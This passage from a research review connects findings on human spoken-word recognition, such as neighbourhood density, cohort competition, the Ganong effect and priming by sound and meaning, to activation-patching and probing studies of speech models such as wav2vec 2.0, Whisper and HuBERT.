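A speech recogniser does the listener's task, so the results on human word recognition are the relevant ones, at least for English. Vitevitch and Luce review Spanish studies that found the reverse of the English pattern in both listening and speaking. They suggest several possible reasons, including that Spanish words are longer and that similar-sounding ones are more often related in meaning. *Jiwar*, a database and calculator of neighbourhood measures for 40 languages, notes that studies of spoken French disagree on the direction of the effect. A researcher testing a multilingual model therefore can't assume the English effect will hold in other languages.

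### Competitors that share the beginning of a word

In the cohort model, which William Marslen-Wilson and Alan Welsh developed in the 1970s, words compete when they begin with the same sounds. The first vowel of "elephant" activates "elephant", "elevator", "entertain" and "escalator". When /l/ arrives, "entertain" and "escalator" drop out. The listener recognizes the word at about the /f/, when only "elephant" is left.

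"Elevator" competes with "elephant" in this model although it is not a neighbour. "Rice" is a neighbour of "lice", but a clear /l/ would rule it out from the start. The original cohort model also assumed that extra competitors did not make a word harder to recognise, provided the word became unique at the same point, but the density experiments contradicted this. Many short words also don't become unique before they end. For example, "car" is also the start of "carbohydrate".

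The order of sounds still matters, which a simple count of neighbours doesn't capture. *The Roles of Consonant, Rime, and Tone in Mandarin Spoken Word Recognition* tracked people's eye movements while they listened to words such as "táng" (candy). "Tāng" (soup) and "táo" (peach) attracted similar numbers of glances, but "yáng" (sheep) attracted far fewer, even though all three differ from "táng" in one component. The simple form of the neighbourhood activation model predicts that all three would compete equally.

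By analogy, when speech is clear, "light" should compete with "lice" more than "rice" does, because "light" and "lice" begin the same way. Noise can reverse this by hiding the first consonant, where most of the errors in the Dutch hearing-test study occurred. Similarly, an intervention that disturbs the time steps of the /l/ should favour "rice", "mice" and "nice", while one that disturbs those of the final /s/ should favour "light", "like" and "line". These effects may overlap more in the upper layers, where time steps share information.

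### How vocabulary can change the sound that people report

In the Ganong effect, listeners' knowledge of words influences how they identify an ambiguous sound. If an artificial consonant halfway between /g/ and /k/ comes before "-ift", listeners tend to report /g/, because "gift" is a word and "kift" isn't. If the same consonant comes before "-iss", they tend to report /k/, because "kiss" is a word.

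Similarity to known words can change which sound listeners report without any change in meaning. Newman and colleagues (1997), whose experiment Vitevitch and Luce describe in their 2016 review, tested this with nonwords, which have no meaning. Listeners heard an ambiguous consonant between /g/ and /k/ at the start of an item that could be either "gice" or "kice". They reported /g/ more often, and "gice" resembles more real words than "kice" does. In the pair "gipe" and "kipe", "kipe" resembles more real words, and listeners favoured /k/.

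Here listeners are more likely to report an item that has many similar-sounding words, or neighbours, whereas in the earlier experiments having many neighbours made words harder to recognise. The two results are compatible because many similar words can jointly support the sound they share while competing with one another. *Phonetic categorization in phonological lexical neighborhoods* describes both helpful and harmful effects of neighbours on identifying sounds, and suggests that neighbours with the same beginning may act differently from those that rhyme. An abstract from the *ASA 127th Meeting M.I.T. 1994 June 6-10* (1994) adds that differences in the number of neighbours may explain why earlier studies of the Ganong effect got varying results.

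The effect suggests a test for interventions. If an intervention makes /l/ ambiguous with /r/, the model's knowledge of words should keep "lunch" from becoming "runch" but help the nonword "lound" become "round". If the output shows this asymmetry, that knowledge is influencing the result. If "lunch" becomes "runch" just as readily, the change in the consonant is enough to explain both results.

### Do speech models show the same competition?

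Older recognisers had an explicit vocabulary and a separate language model, so their design included some form of competition between words. Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010), in *Which Words Are Hard to Recognize?*, analysed the errors of two such systems on conversational speech. Error rates were higher for what they call "doubly confusable" pairs, words that sound alike and to which the language model assigns similar probabilities in that position. They proposed that such pairs, rather than simply having many similar-sounding neighbours, might explain many of the errors human listeners make on similar-sounding words.

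Under this proposal, a neighbour interferes with recognition only if it also fits the context. "Lice" and "rice" are easy to confuse after "the next word is", where both fit, but much less so after "a bowl of boiled". Counting neighbours in a dictionary gives "lice" the same density in both contexts. For a recogniser that uses context, the weight *f* in the probability rule should therefore be the word's probability in that sentence, not its overall frequency.

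In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) measured how a language model affects such errors. They ran wav2vec 2.0 on interviews from Washington, DC, and examined words that speakers often shorten, such as "test" without its final /t/. That shortened form has 21 neighbours, including "guess" and "ten". With no external language model, 1,006 of the 12,734 errors on these words (7.9%) were neighbours of what the speaker had said. Adding a language model of five-word sequences reduced this to 277 of 8,283 (3.3%). Neighbour errors fell by 72%, compared with 35% for all errors on these words.

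The real benefit is probably smaller, because the language model's training text included transcripts of the interviews used in the test. The study also didn't test whether words with more neighbours produced more errors. But it does show that the one-sound definition can capture only a small share of errors. The transcription study in the first section, which used different speech and a looser definition, found that most wrong words had some phonetic similarity to the correct ones. A researcher who counts only one-sound neighbours after an intervention could miss most sound-alike errors.

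Competition also appears in visually grounded models, which learn to match spoken descriptions with pictures and never learn from text. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) reviews two studies in which researchers played such models progressively longer parts of words. In the first, Havard and colleagues (2019) used words with the same beginning, such as "plate" and "player". Human listeners keep several candidates active while they hear the shared beginning, but the model tended to settle on one and switch when later sounds contradicted it.

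In the second study, Merkx and colleagues (2023) found that nouns were harder to recognise when more words shared their beginning. Having more similar-sounding words helped recognition overall, but the benefit shrank as words became more frequent in the training data. Merkx and colleagues suggest that similar words give the model extra practice with the sounds of rare words, while the model already has enough practice with common words, so competition makes them harder to recognise. Both studies used small models from before 2025, and their results may not hold for a speech LLM trained on far more speech and text.

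### Sound sequences, vocabulary and meaning in wav2vec 2.0

Two studies from 2024 tested the fine-tuned version of wav2vec 2.0, which spells its output letter by letter. The first is about phonotactics, the rules and tendencies for which sounds can follow which. English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but almost never "sr". De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, synthesised 11 steps between /l/ and /r/ and placed them after /t/ and /s/ in nonwords such as "trih" and "slih".

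The model switched from preferring "L" to preferring "R" at step 4 after /t/, but only at step 6 after /s/. This bias began to appear around the fourth of the model's 12 transformer layers. A version trained only on recordings, without transcripts, showed a weaker bias, while an untrained network and one trained on non-speech sounds showed none. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema used nonwords so that vocabulary wouldn't affect the result, and they caution that they can't tell from one pair of contexts how general the effect is.

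This matters for /l/–/r/ errors because it adds a source of expectation below the level of words. If an intervention weakens the /l/ in a model's encoding, the neighbouring sounds may determine whether the output has "L" or "R". For example, the frequencies of "gl" and "gr" could affect the outcome for "glass" and "grass", where the consonant follows a /g/, unlike in "lice" and "rice", where it starts the word.

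*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) compares the roles of neighbouring sounds, vocabulary and meaning. In fluent English, the /n/ of "clean" often becomes [m] before the /p/ of "pan", because the lips are already closing. Listeners still hear "clean pan", an effect called compensation for assimilation.

Pouw and colleagues first used words that become nonwords when the consonant changes. In 48 recordings the change was natural, as in "cleam pan", and in another 48 it wasn't, as in "cleam spoon". The model restored the original consonant more often in the natural cases, so it used the following sound. But it also did so in about 40% of the unnatural cases, which suggests that it relied partly on the fact that "clean" is a word and "cleam" isn't. Familiar word pairs explained only some of this. The model restored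 "mad brother", which never occurs in its fine-tuning transcripts, but wrote "greak match" for a distorted "great match", which occurs 43 times.

The second experiment used words that become other words when their final consonant changes, such as "run", which becomes "rum" in "I think a quick rum picks you up". The model restored the original consonant much less often than in the first experiment and mostly transcribed the word as spoken. This fits an effect of vocabulary, because "rum" is a valid word and needs no correction. The two experiments used different words and speakers, so other differences might contribute, but the results were similar when another speaker recorded both sets.

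To test whether meaning influenced the model, the researchers played a sentence about starting the day with a burst of activity, which favoured "run", before the recording. Human listeners are more likely to consider "run" after such a sentence. The model restored the consonant no more often after this sentence than after silence or an unrelated sentence. The average probability of the original consonant was 0.14 with the helpful sentence and 0.17 without it. In a brief check, Whisper restored consonants more often than wav2vec 2.0 but was also unaffected by the earlier sentence.

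The result for Whisper is consistent with that of Glazer and colleagues, whose unlikely words clashed with other words in the same sentence. It suggests that a model can be sensitive to nearby words, as in "white rice", without using the topic of an earlier sentence.

### What the causal tests add

Pouw and colleagues also intervened on the model with activation patching. The model transcribed "thim packet" as "thin packet" but left "thim leaflet" unchanged. They ran it on the "leaflet" recording and replaced the output of one component at a time with that component's output from the "packet" recording. They did this for the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks, which process each time step separately.

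Replacing a feed-forward block's output at the /l/ of "leaflet" changed "thim" to "thin" when the block was in one of the first five layers. Replacing the output over the whole word had no larger effect, so the single sound /p/ was enough. In layers 6 to 12, the replacement worked only at "thim", because information about the following consonant had already moved there. For this pair, two attention heads in layers 4 and 5 appeared to carry that information.

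This sound-alike shift has a well-supported explanation. The two recordings contain the same distorted word, and the effective replacement covered only a brief stretch around one consonant. The result can be explained without the meaning of "packet" or its identity as a word. However, the design reveals little about the role of vocabulary. Whatever the model has learned about "thin" being a word and "thim" not being one applies equally to both recordings, so swapping activations between them can't isolate its contribution. The feed-forward pattern recurred in several other examples, but the important attention heads varied.

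### What density predicts for interventions

The probability rule also predicts how a disturbance will affect different words. Suppose that, before an intervention, a model assigns 0.9 to the sounds of the spoken word and 0.005 to those of each neighbour. The intervention changes these to 0.4 and 0.04. These numbers are invented, and they are the same for every word:

| Neighbours | Errors before | Errors after |
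|---|---|---|
| 2, as common as the spoken word | 1% | 17% |
| 10, as common as the spoken word | 5% | 50% |
| 10, twice as common as the spoken word | 10% | 67% |

The same disturbance produces about three times as many sound-alike errors for the word with ten neighbours as for the word with two, and even more if those neighbours are common. If a researcher compares animal names with abstract nouns, and the animal names are mostly short words like "cat" and "rat", the animal names will probably change more often because they have more neighbours. This could look like a selective effect on the meaning of animal words. Matching the two sets for density and frequency removes this explanation.

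A density effect is also poor evidence that an intervention acted on competition itself, because Luce and Pisoni's listeners showed the same effect in ordinary noise. To show that competition changed, the researcher would need to find a larger density effect than noise produces at the same accuracy, without a matching change in how the model identifies the same consonants in nonwords.

Word frequency can also bias errors in one direction. If /l/ and /r/ are equally easy to mistake for each other, the rule predicts that "lice" will become "rice" more often than the reverse, because "rice" is more common. This would happen even in a neutral sentence and without any change in how the model represents either word's meaning.

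## How did priming experiments separate sound from meaning?

Density and frequency help predict which words listeners will confuse, but they don't show whether a listener also thought of what the wrong word means. Psychologists have studied this with priming. A person sees or hears one word, the prime, shortly before responding to another, the target. The researcher compares responses to the same target after a related prime and after an unrelated one:

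$$\text{priming effect} = RT(\text{target after related prime}) - RT(\text{target after unrelated prime})$$

*RT* is the response time. A negative result means the related prime sped up the response (facilitation), and a positive one means it slowed the response (inhibition). Because the target is the same in both conditions, the effects of its length, frequency and number of neighbours cancel out. The prime can be related to the target in meaning or in sound, so a researcher can test each relation separately.

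### Priming by meaning

Meyer and Schvaneveldt gave the classic demonstration in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words* (1971). They showed 12 high-school students two strings of letters, one above the other, and asked them to press "yes" if both were words. Some pairs were strongly associated, such as "bread" and "butter" or "nurse" and "doctor". Swapping the second words produced unassociated pairs, such as "bread" and "doctor". The students took an average of 855 milliseconds to accept the associated pairs and 940 milliseconds to accept the unassociated ones.

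Both conditions contain the same words, so the 85-millisecond difference must come from how the words are paired, not from some words being shorter or more common. Later priming studies use the same kind of control.

Meyer and Schvaneveldt warned that the students might have shown the effect without retrieving any meanings. If memory stores associated words close together, moving from "bread" to "butter" could be quick even for someone who only checks whether each is a word. The pairs came from lists of the first words people think of when given another word. "Bread" and "butter" also often occur together, so associated pairs like this can't show whether the effect comes from meaning or from how predictable a word is in context.

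### Priming by sound

A prime that sounds like the target can slow people down or speed them up. The neighbourhood activation model predicts that a similar-sounding prime should make a word harder to recognise, because the prime is still active and competes with it. Goldinger and colleagues tested this with sixty students, who heard a clear prime and then, 50 milliseconds later, a target word in white noise. They typed the target they heard. The target "veer", for example, came after either "bull", which sounds similar, or "gum", which does not.

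The researchers used confusion matrices to choose pairs such as "bull" and "veer", which have no speech sound in common but whose sounds listeners easily confuse. Listeners therefore couldn't guess the target by expecting a sound to repeat. The students identified fewer targets after similar primes, though the difference was statistically reliable in three of the eight conditions, all with rare primes. In a repetition, 38 new students also recognized targets less accurately after similar primes. When the researchers lengthened the gap to 500 milliseconds, the effect of the prime disappeared, while the effects of density and frequency remained. This suggests that the prime's effect came from brief activation rather than deliberate guessing, which should work at least as well with more time.

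*Phonetic priming, neighborhood activation, and PARSYN* (Luce, Goldinger and colleagues, 2000) found the same effect without noise. Students repeated words such as "thumb" after a similar-sounding prime ("fawn") or an unrelated one ("cheat"). Similar primes delayed them by 11 milliseconds when the prime was more common than the target and by 26 milliseconds when it was rarer, although the difference between the two delays was not reliable. A 500-millisecond gap between prime and target again removed the effect.

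When the prime and target share actual sounds, the outcome depends on where those sounds are. Dufour and Peereman (2003), in *Inhibitory priming effect in auditory word recognition*, asked French students to repeat words that began like the prime:

| Prime and target | Sounds shared at the start | Sounds that differ at the end | Effect on response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brise" (breeze), "brique" (brick) | 3 | 1 | 15 ms slower |
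| "braise" (embers), "brique" | 2 | 2 | no reliable effect |
| "bol" (bowl), "botte" (boot) | 2 | 1 | 10 ms slower |
| "bagarre" (fight), "bagage" (luggage) | 4 | 1 | 23 ms slower |
| "baguette", "bagage" | 3 | 2 | no reliable effect |

People slowed down when only the last sound in a pair differed, even if the pair shared just two sounds, but not when the last two sounds differed, even if the pair shared three. Grouping the pairs by the number of shared sounds would hide this pattern.

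Rhymes have the opposite effect, speeding up word recognition. In *Rime Priming Effects in Spoken Word Recognition*, Dufour, Mirault and Grainger (2024) asked 150 French speakers online to decide whether spoken items were words. They accepted "corde" (rope) 92 milliseconds faster after the made-up word "vorde" than after the unrelated "pulte". Even "vodre", which has the final two consonants in the wrong order, sped up responses by 20 milliseconds. Because "vorde" has no entry in memory and no meaning, Dufour and colleagues attribute the effect to the sounds and pairs of sounds that the two items share, rather than to whole words.

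Like neighbourhood density, sound similarity doesn't have one characteristic effect. Help from shared sounds and competition from a similar word can occur together and partly cancel out.

### When people guess from the pattern

Some sound priming comes from people noticing how the experiment works. In Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2002), *Bias effects in facilitatory phonological priming*, listeners accepted "lamp" as a word faster after "ramp" than after "pink". This benefit shrank greatly when the researchers added nonwords that nearly rhymed with their primes, such as "sulsh" after "bulk". Without those nonwords, a listener who heard the start of a rhyme could lean towards answering "word". The French rhyme experiment largely avoids this problem because its nonword targets rhymed with their primes as often as its word targets did.

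The slowing effect is also open to this objection. Dufour and Peereman discuss a study by Mark Pitt and Lisa Shoaf in which words with shared beginnings slowed people only early in the session, perhaps because the first related pair surprised them. Dufour and Peereman reply that their own practice trials already contained related pairs. They also kept related pairs to 25% of trials, and the later rhyme study kept them to 20%, so that people had less reason to look for a pattern.

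Other researchers have manipulated listeners' strategies directly. In *Cleaving automatic processes from strategic biases in phonological priming*, McQueen and Sereno taught Dutch listeners what to expect after particular primes, to separate expectation from automatic effects of sound. In *Form-Based Priming in Spoken Word Recognition*, Goldinger, Luce and colleagues compared two kinds of sound priming in five experiments. "Bull" helps listeners recognise "beer", which repeats its first sound, but hinders recognition of "veer". According to Luce and colleagues, changing people's strategies did not affect the "veer" type of priming, whereas the "beer" type appeared to be partly strategic.

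Form priming might reflect only physical overlap between the two signals. Meade, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Are form priming effects phonological or perceptual?*, point out that no speech experiment on people can rule this out, because everyone who can hear speech has already learned a system of speech sounds. They studied American Sign Language instead, where people who don't know the language can still see the signs. Speech models make this control easier, since a researcher can repeat the whole comparison on an untrained network or one trained on non-speech sounds, as de Heer Kloots and Zuidema did for /l/ and /r/.

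### Hearing part of one word and reading another

Cross-modal priming presents one word as speech and the other as print or a picture, so the two signals don't overlap. In *Using eye movements to track the spread of semantic activation*, Yee and Sedivy describe a typical result, in which people who hear only "silv", the start of "silver", are then faster to decide that the written string "bronze" is a word. Yee and Sedivy credit such findings to work by William Marslen-Wilson, Pienie Zwitserlood and others from the late 1980s onwards. "Silv" and "bronze" look and sound nothing alike, so the effect has to pass through "silver" and its connection with "bronze", even though the listener never heard the whole word "silver".

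At that point, as in the cohort model, other words with the same beginning may be active too. Similarly, a word with two meanings can briefly activate both. The teaching page *Cross modal lexical decision* describes an experiment by William Onifer and David Swinney (1981) in which people heard an ambiguous word in a sentence that favoured one of its meanings. Immediately after hearing the word, they responded faster to written words related to either meaning. After 1.5 seconds, they responded faster only to words related to the meaning that fit the sentence. Testing only at 1.5 seconds would have missed the activation of the other meaning.

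A picture can still bring the sound of a word to mind. McQueen and Huettig (2013), in *Interference of spoken word recognition through phonological priming from visual objects*, showed Dutch speakers a picture before they heard a word. A picture of an arrow ("pijl") could come before "pijn" (pain), which begins like "pijl", or "zwaard" (sword), which belongs to the same category as an arrow. They found that similar sound interfered with recognition of the spoken word, while similar meaning helped it. The picture made no sound, so the interference must have come from its name, which people retrieved without being asked.

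Readers also activate the sounds of words. *Listeners and Readers Generalize Their Experience With Word Meanings Across Modalities* describes a study in which hearing or reading "week" made people more likely to complete "wea__" as "weak". Reading "teak", which is spelled like "weak" but sounds different, had no significant effect.

Priming by meaning also depends on whether a word is heard alone or in a sentence. In Norris, Cutler and colleagues (2006), *Phonological and conceptual activation in speech comprehension*, hearing "date" on its own sped up responses to the written word "time", but hearing it in a sentence did not. Hearing "date" in a sentence could still speed up responses to the written word "date". A word's form can therefore be active without measurably affecting related words, so a lack of priming by meaning does not show that the listener failed to recognise the word.

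When a sentence does help, researchers disagree about why. *Effects of the semantic context on the processing of careful and casual speech* describes two views: either a predictable word is easier to fit into the sentence's meaning after listeners recognize it, or listeners consider fewer candidate words from the start. Only the second would change which sound-alike word a person reports.

### From "logs" to "lock" to "key"

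Sound and meaning can also act in sequence. In Yee and Sedivy (2006), *Eye Movements to Pictures Reveal Transient Semantic Activation During Spoken Word Recognition*, people who heard "lock" tended to look at a picture of a key as well as at the lock. Huang and Snedeker (2011) explain that in the second experiment, adults whose task was to select a picture of logs also looked briefly at a key, although the display contained no lock. The first sounds of "logs" presumably activated "lock", which then activated "key".

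People who look at a key when they hear "logs" are responding to the key's meaning, since "logs" and "key" sound quite different, but the response started with the resemblance between "logs" and "lock". Eye movements make this chain plausible because they show how early meaning becomes active. In the conference paper that described "silv" and "bronze", Yee and Sedivy had asked 24 people to point to objects such as a bike while a related object such as a car was also in view. Their gaze began to favour the related object about 570 milliseconds after the word began. If planning an eye movement takes 200 milliseconds, the related meaning was active by about 370 milliseconds. The words lasted 517 milliseconds on average, so most had not yet ended by then, and similar-sounding words could still have been active.

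The chain also runs from meaning to sound. *Cascadedness in Chinese written word production* describes an experiment by Robert Peterson and Pamela Savoy in which people saw a picture of a couch and then had to read out a different word. They read "soda" faster than an unrelated word. Nobody had said "sofa", but it means the same as "couch" and sounds like "soda".

Suppose an intervention on a recording of "lice" raises the score of "noodles". This could be a change in meaning, since the two words sound different, or it could come from a change in the consonant that activated "rice" and, with it, "noodles". To test this, the researcher has to check whether the score of "rice" also rises, and whether "noodles" still rises when the original word is "fleas", which is close to "lice" in meaning but would not become a food word with the same consonant change.

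Sound can easily affect how a small neural network represents meaning. In *A Neural Network Model of Lexical Competition during Infant Spoken Word Recognition*, Duta and Plunkett (2020) trained networks on 200 nouns that toddlers know. Each network received a word one speech sound at a time and had to produce a list of numbers representing the word's meaning and appearance. The target numbers for meaning came from word vectors based on which words occur together in text, and those for appearance came from an image-recognition network.

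After training their model, Duta and Plunkett simulated trials with four candidate objects. One had a name that started with the same sound as the spoken word, one was related to the word in meaning, one looked like the object the word named, and one was unrelated. Early in the word, the model's output was closest to the object whose name started with the same sound. Later it moved towards the objects related in meaning or appearance.

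The network's output contained no sound information, and the network had no connections from meaning back to sound. The output moved towards a sound-alike word's meaning only because the first sound was compatible with that word. A probe for meaning in a speech model could therefore detect the meaning of a word that nobody said, just because it begins like the spoken one. The simulation used only 18 target words and idealised speech sounds instead of recordings, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in a model such as Whisper.

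### When related words slow speakers down

In picture-word interference experiments, people name a picture while ignoring a distractor, usually a word. They name a picture of a dog more slowly when the distractor is "cat" than when it is an unrelated word such as "car", according to *Error-based learning and lexical competition in word production*. A distractor that sounds similar, such as "doll", tends to make "dog" easier to say.

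Herbert Schriefers, Antje Meyer and Willem Levelt (1990) played distractors over headphones and varied when they began. A distractor related in meaning slowed people down when it began 150 milliseconds before the picture appeared. One related in sound sped them up when it began with the picture or 150 milliseconds after it. Because the meaning effect occurred earlier than the sound effect, the results fit the idea that speakers first choose a word by its meaning and then retrieve its sounds. Neither result alone would support that order.

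The type of meaning relation matters too. The collection *Accessing Conceptual Representations for Speaking* (2016) notes that the word "cat" hinders naming a dog, while an associated word such as "leash" may help or hinder. *Investigating the flow of information during speaking* used distractor pictures instead of words. Associated pictures sped up naming by 37 milliseconds, but pictures from the same category made almost no difference (2 milliseconds). Pictures whose names shared part of the target word sped up naming by 33 milliseconds, even though participants didn't have to name those pictures.

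Whether a prime helps or hinders therefore can't show whether its effect comes from meaning or sound. A picture of an arrow helps a listener recognise the related word "sword", but the distractor word "cat" slows a speaker naming a picture of a dog, even though both pairs are related in meaning. Many researchers attribute the slowing to competition between words, but others argue that a speaker says whichever word first becomes active enough, however active the other words are. *Distinct Patterns of Brain Activity Characterise Lexical Activation and Competition in Spoken Word Production* discusses a case where related words slowed naming while brain recordings showed signs of facilitation. Its explanation is that the distractor and the picture activate each other, which makes the picture easier to process but also makes the distractor a stronger competitor.

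### Turning the controls into patching experiments

Activation patching has a similar structure to priming. The reference recording, which supplies the stored activation, acts as the prime, and the recording that the model is transcribing acts as the target. The main controls from priming have counterparts:

| Control in priming | Why researchers use it | Counterpart in patching |
|---|---|---|
| Re-pair the same primes and targets | Removes differences between individual words | Re-pair the same reference and original recordings |
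| Use few related trials | Discourages guessing from a pattern | Run each pair separately and clear earlier transcripts |
| Vary the delay | Shows when each kind of relation has an effect | Vary the layer and the time step |
| Change the modality | Removes overlap in the signal | Take the reference activation from text, if the model accepts text |

Re-pairing is the easiest to adopt. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether activations from "mouse" support "rat" because of their related meanings. A second pair, "fork" and "spoon", provides the baseline. The researcher patches both references into both originals and records the score *s* of the correct word each time:

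$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{\big[s(\text{rat} \mid \text{mouse}) - s(\text{rat} \mid \text{fork})\big] + \big[s(\text{spoon} \mid \text{fork}) - s(\text{spoon} \mid \text{mouse})\big]\Big\}$$

If meaning had no effect but the "mouse" recording were more disruptive than "fork", "mouse" might lower either correct word's score by 3 and "fork" by 1. For "rat", the related reference, "mouse", would then seem to do harm, with a difference of −2. For "spoon", the related reference, "fork", would seem to help, with a difference of +2. The average is zero, the correct result. With a single unrelated reference, or with white noise, the researcher could not tell the disruption from an effect of meaning.

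Re-pairing can't control for how similar the two words in a pair sound. If the related pair were "cat" and "rat", pairing each with a different word would remove the similarity in sound along with the similarity in meaning. The researcher therefore has to measure how similar the words in each pair sound, preferably with the model's own confusion matrix, and choose related and unrelated pairs that match on this measure.

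A typed reference word is a useful comparison in a speech LLM because it contains no acoustic signal. It may still carry information about pronunciation, as the arrow picture and the written "week" did for people. If typed "mouse" supports spoken "rat", the effect can't depend on acoustic overlap, but it could depend on associations between words or on what the model has learned about their forms.

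### Where the analogy fails

In priming, the person still hears all of the target word, "veer", with some activation left over from the prime, "bull". A complete patch instead overwrites the original word's activation at the patched location. If the output then resembles the reference word, the patch may only have carried most of that word across. Blending in a small share of the reference, with α well below 1, is closer to priming.

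A model's layers also don't correspond to the delays in a priming experiment. Activation from a prime fades within half a second or so, but a patched activation stays as it is until later layers process it. An effect that appears only when the researcher patches early layers is not necessarily brief, because the relevant information may have moved to another time step by later layers, as it did when Pouw and colleagues patched wav2vec 2.0.

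People's response times have no direct equivalent either, because a network performs much the same computation for an easy word as for a hard one. The model's scores for words can replace them, but if the model already gives the correct word a probability near 1 when the recording is clear, a prime can barely raise it. Adding noise to the target, as Goldinger and colleagues did, leaves room for both facilitation and inhibition.

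An advantage of patching over priming is that the researcher chooses where in the network to act, whereas an effect in human response times could arise anywhere between the ear and the response. But a patch copies all the information at its location, including information about the speaker's voice and the background noise.

### Priming tests without patching

Researchers can also prime a model through its ordinary input. Pouw and colleagues effectively did this in their experiment with "run" and "rum", using the earlier sentence as the prime, and found no benefit. But "date" in a sentence failed to prime "time" even in people, so it would be useful to test single spoken words before concluding that such models have no priming by meaning.

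*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) shows how to apply the subtraction to the activations of text models. Li adapted materials from psychology experiments with people. The sentences had ordinary grammatical patterns filled with randomly chosen words, so the words gave little clue to what the sentences were about. Li measured how far the activation of each sentence's verb was from those of four common verbs, only one of which matched the meaning of the pattern. Li concluded from this and a sentence-sorting test that the models had learned something about the patterns themselves.

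A researcher could make the same measurement on a speech model by playing "logs" and tracking, layer by layer, whether the activation moves closer to that of "key" than to that of an unrelated word that sounds equally different from "logs". If it does, repeating the test with "timber", which is related to "logs" but sounds nothing like "lock", would show whether the movement depends on "logs" sounding like "lock".

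## Do speech models represent how words sound or what they mean?

Testing whether "logs" activates "key" in a speech model is easier to interpret if we know how such models represent words. In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of words that sound alike with pairs that mean the same, using six encoders trained on recordings without transcripts, including versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. In every layer of every encoder, words that sound alike had more similar activations than words that mean the same.

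On this evidence, an intervention on such an encoder is more likely to change sound than meaning. Later studies found information about meaning that this comparison misses, mostly in models that had learned to translate or that contain a language model.

### Near-homophones and synonyms

Choi and colleagues cut single words out of recordings of read English and ran the encoder on each word separately, so that the rest of the sentence couldn't influence the result. They averaged a layer's activations over the word to get one vector, then measured the cosine similarity of pairs of vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

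The activations of these encoders all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words had similarities close to 1. The researchers therefore subtracted the average for random pairs:

$$S_{\text{type}} = \overline{\cos(u,v)}_{\text{type}} - \overline{\cos(u,v)}_{\text{random}}$$

The researchers took synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. To find near-homophones, they divided the edit distance between two words by the number of sounds in the longer word and accepted pairs that scored 0.4 or less. Only about one random pair in a thousand meets this threshold. "Lice" and "rice" qualify (one change in three sounds, 0.33), as do "bread" and "braids" (two changes in five, 0.4). "Tie" and "die" are phonological neighbours but do not qualify, because one change in two sounds gives 0.5.

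Synonyms were more similar than random pairs but much less similar than near-homophones. It is unclear how much of the synonyms' advantage over random pairs reflects meaning. WordNet groups "study" with "take" in one sense of "study", so some of the pairs are poor synonyms, which would shrink the advantage. But synonyms are usually the same part of speech, and random pairs often aren't, so some of the advantage could be grammatical.

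### Good results without meaning

Encoders like these had already done well on tests that supposedly require meaning. In Fluent Speech Commands, a classifier sorts spoken commands into 31 intents, and classifiers that use a self-supervised encoder's activations can reach over 99% accuracy. Choi and colleagues replaced each command with a "bag of words", a count of how often each word occurs in it. The counts identify the words but not their order or meaning. A simple decision tree trained on these counts scored 100%, even on commands from new speakers. On this dataset and a second one about smart lights, the bag of words matched or beat the encoders in almost every comparison.

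The bag of words had the advantage of starting from the correct words instead of audio, but a classifier can still pass these tests just by identifying words. So if an intervention on an encoder lowers intent accuracy, the cause could be poorer recognition of sounds.

The term "semantic tokens" can also mislead. Many speech systems convert recordings into discrete units, often by clustering the activations of a model such as HuBERT, and researchers call these units semantic. *Entropy-based Coarse and Compressed Semantic Speech Representation Learning* (2025) acknowledges that they may mainly encode phonetic structure. In *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of synonyms and near-homophones on four systems that produce speech tokens. All four preserved more information about sound than about meaning, and in two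 of them, synonyms were often no closer than random pairs. In a third, Mimi, developers call the first layer of tokens "semantic" because it was trained to imitate a self-supervised encoder, but these tokens correlated with the shape of speakers' vocal tracts in MRI videos. A study that changes "semantic tokens" and gets sound-alike words may therefore have changed only the sounds.

### Word identity is not word meaning

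Cosine similarity can miss information that occupies only a small part of a vector. Suppose a vector has 1,000 numbers of equal size and ten of them represent meaning. Reversing the sign of all ten would lower the similarity only from 1 to 0.98, although a later layer could easily detect the difference. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (Huo and Dunbar, 2026) makes this objection to Choi and colleagues' method.

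Huo and Dunbar instead trained probes to identify words from single time steps of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, after subtracting the average activation for the speech sound at that moment. In the layers that best identified words, the subtraction reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying sounds from around 85% to under 30%. Word accuracy kept the same pattern across layers, peaking at a little over 90% in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. In a stricter test, they subtracted the average for each sequence of three sounds. Accuracy on words of three to six sounds fell substantially but stayed well above the baselines.

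The encoders must therefore combine sounds from a longer stretch of speech, enough to identify the word at any moment within it. Huo and Dunbar point out that this doesn't show what the encoders represent about the word. The probe would do equally well if they represented each word by an arbitrary code number. An intervention on these layers could change which word form the model selects without affecting any representation of meaning.

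Homophones seem to offer a way around this, because they are different words that sound the same. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models on 831 hours of Dutch. They tested whether two recordings of the same word had more similar activations than recordings of two homophones. The models did better on this test than a model trained on non-speech sounds. However, most of the Dutch homophones were forms of the same word that differ in tense or number, so telling them apart requires grammar more than knowledge of what the word stands for. Speakers may also pronounce homophones slightly differently, as the title of *Letters hide the truth from our eyes: English homophones have meaningfully different phonetic realizations* (2026) states for English.

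### False friends

A vector that seems to represent a grammatical meaning may represent a pattern of sounds. Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, tested this with arithmetic on the activations of wav2vec 2.0, similar to the arithmetic that *[b] = [d]* applied to single consonants. Subtracting "daughter" from "daughters" and adding "lip" should give a vector close to "lips":

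$$\hat{d} = v_{\text{daughters}} - v_{\text{daughter}} + v_{\text{lip}}$$

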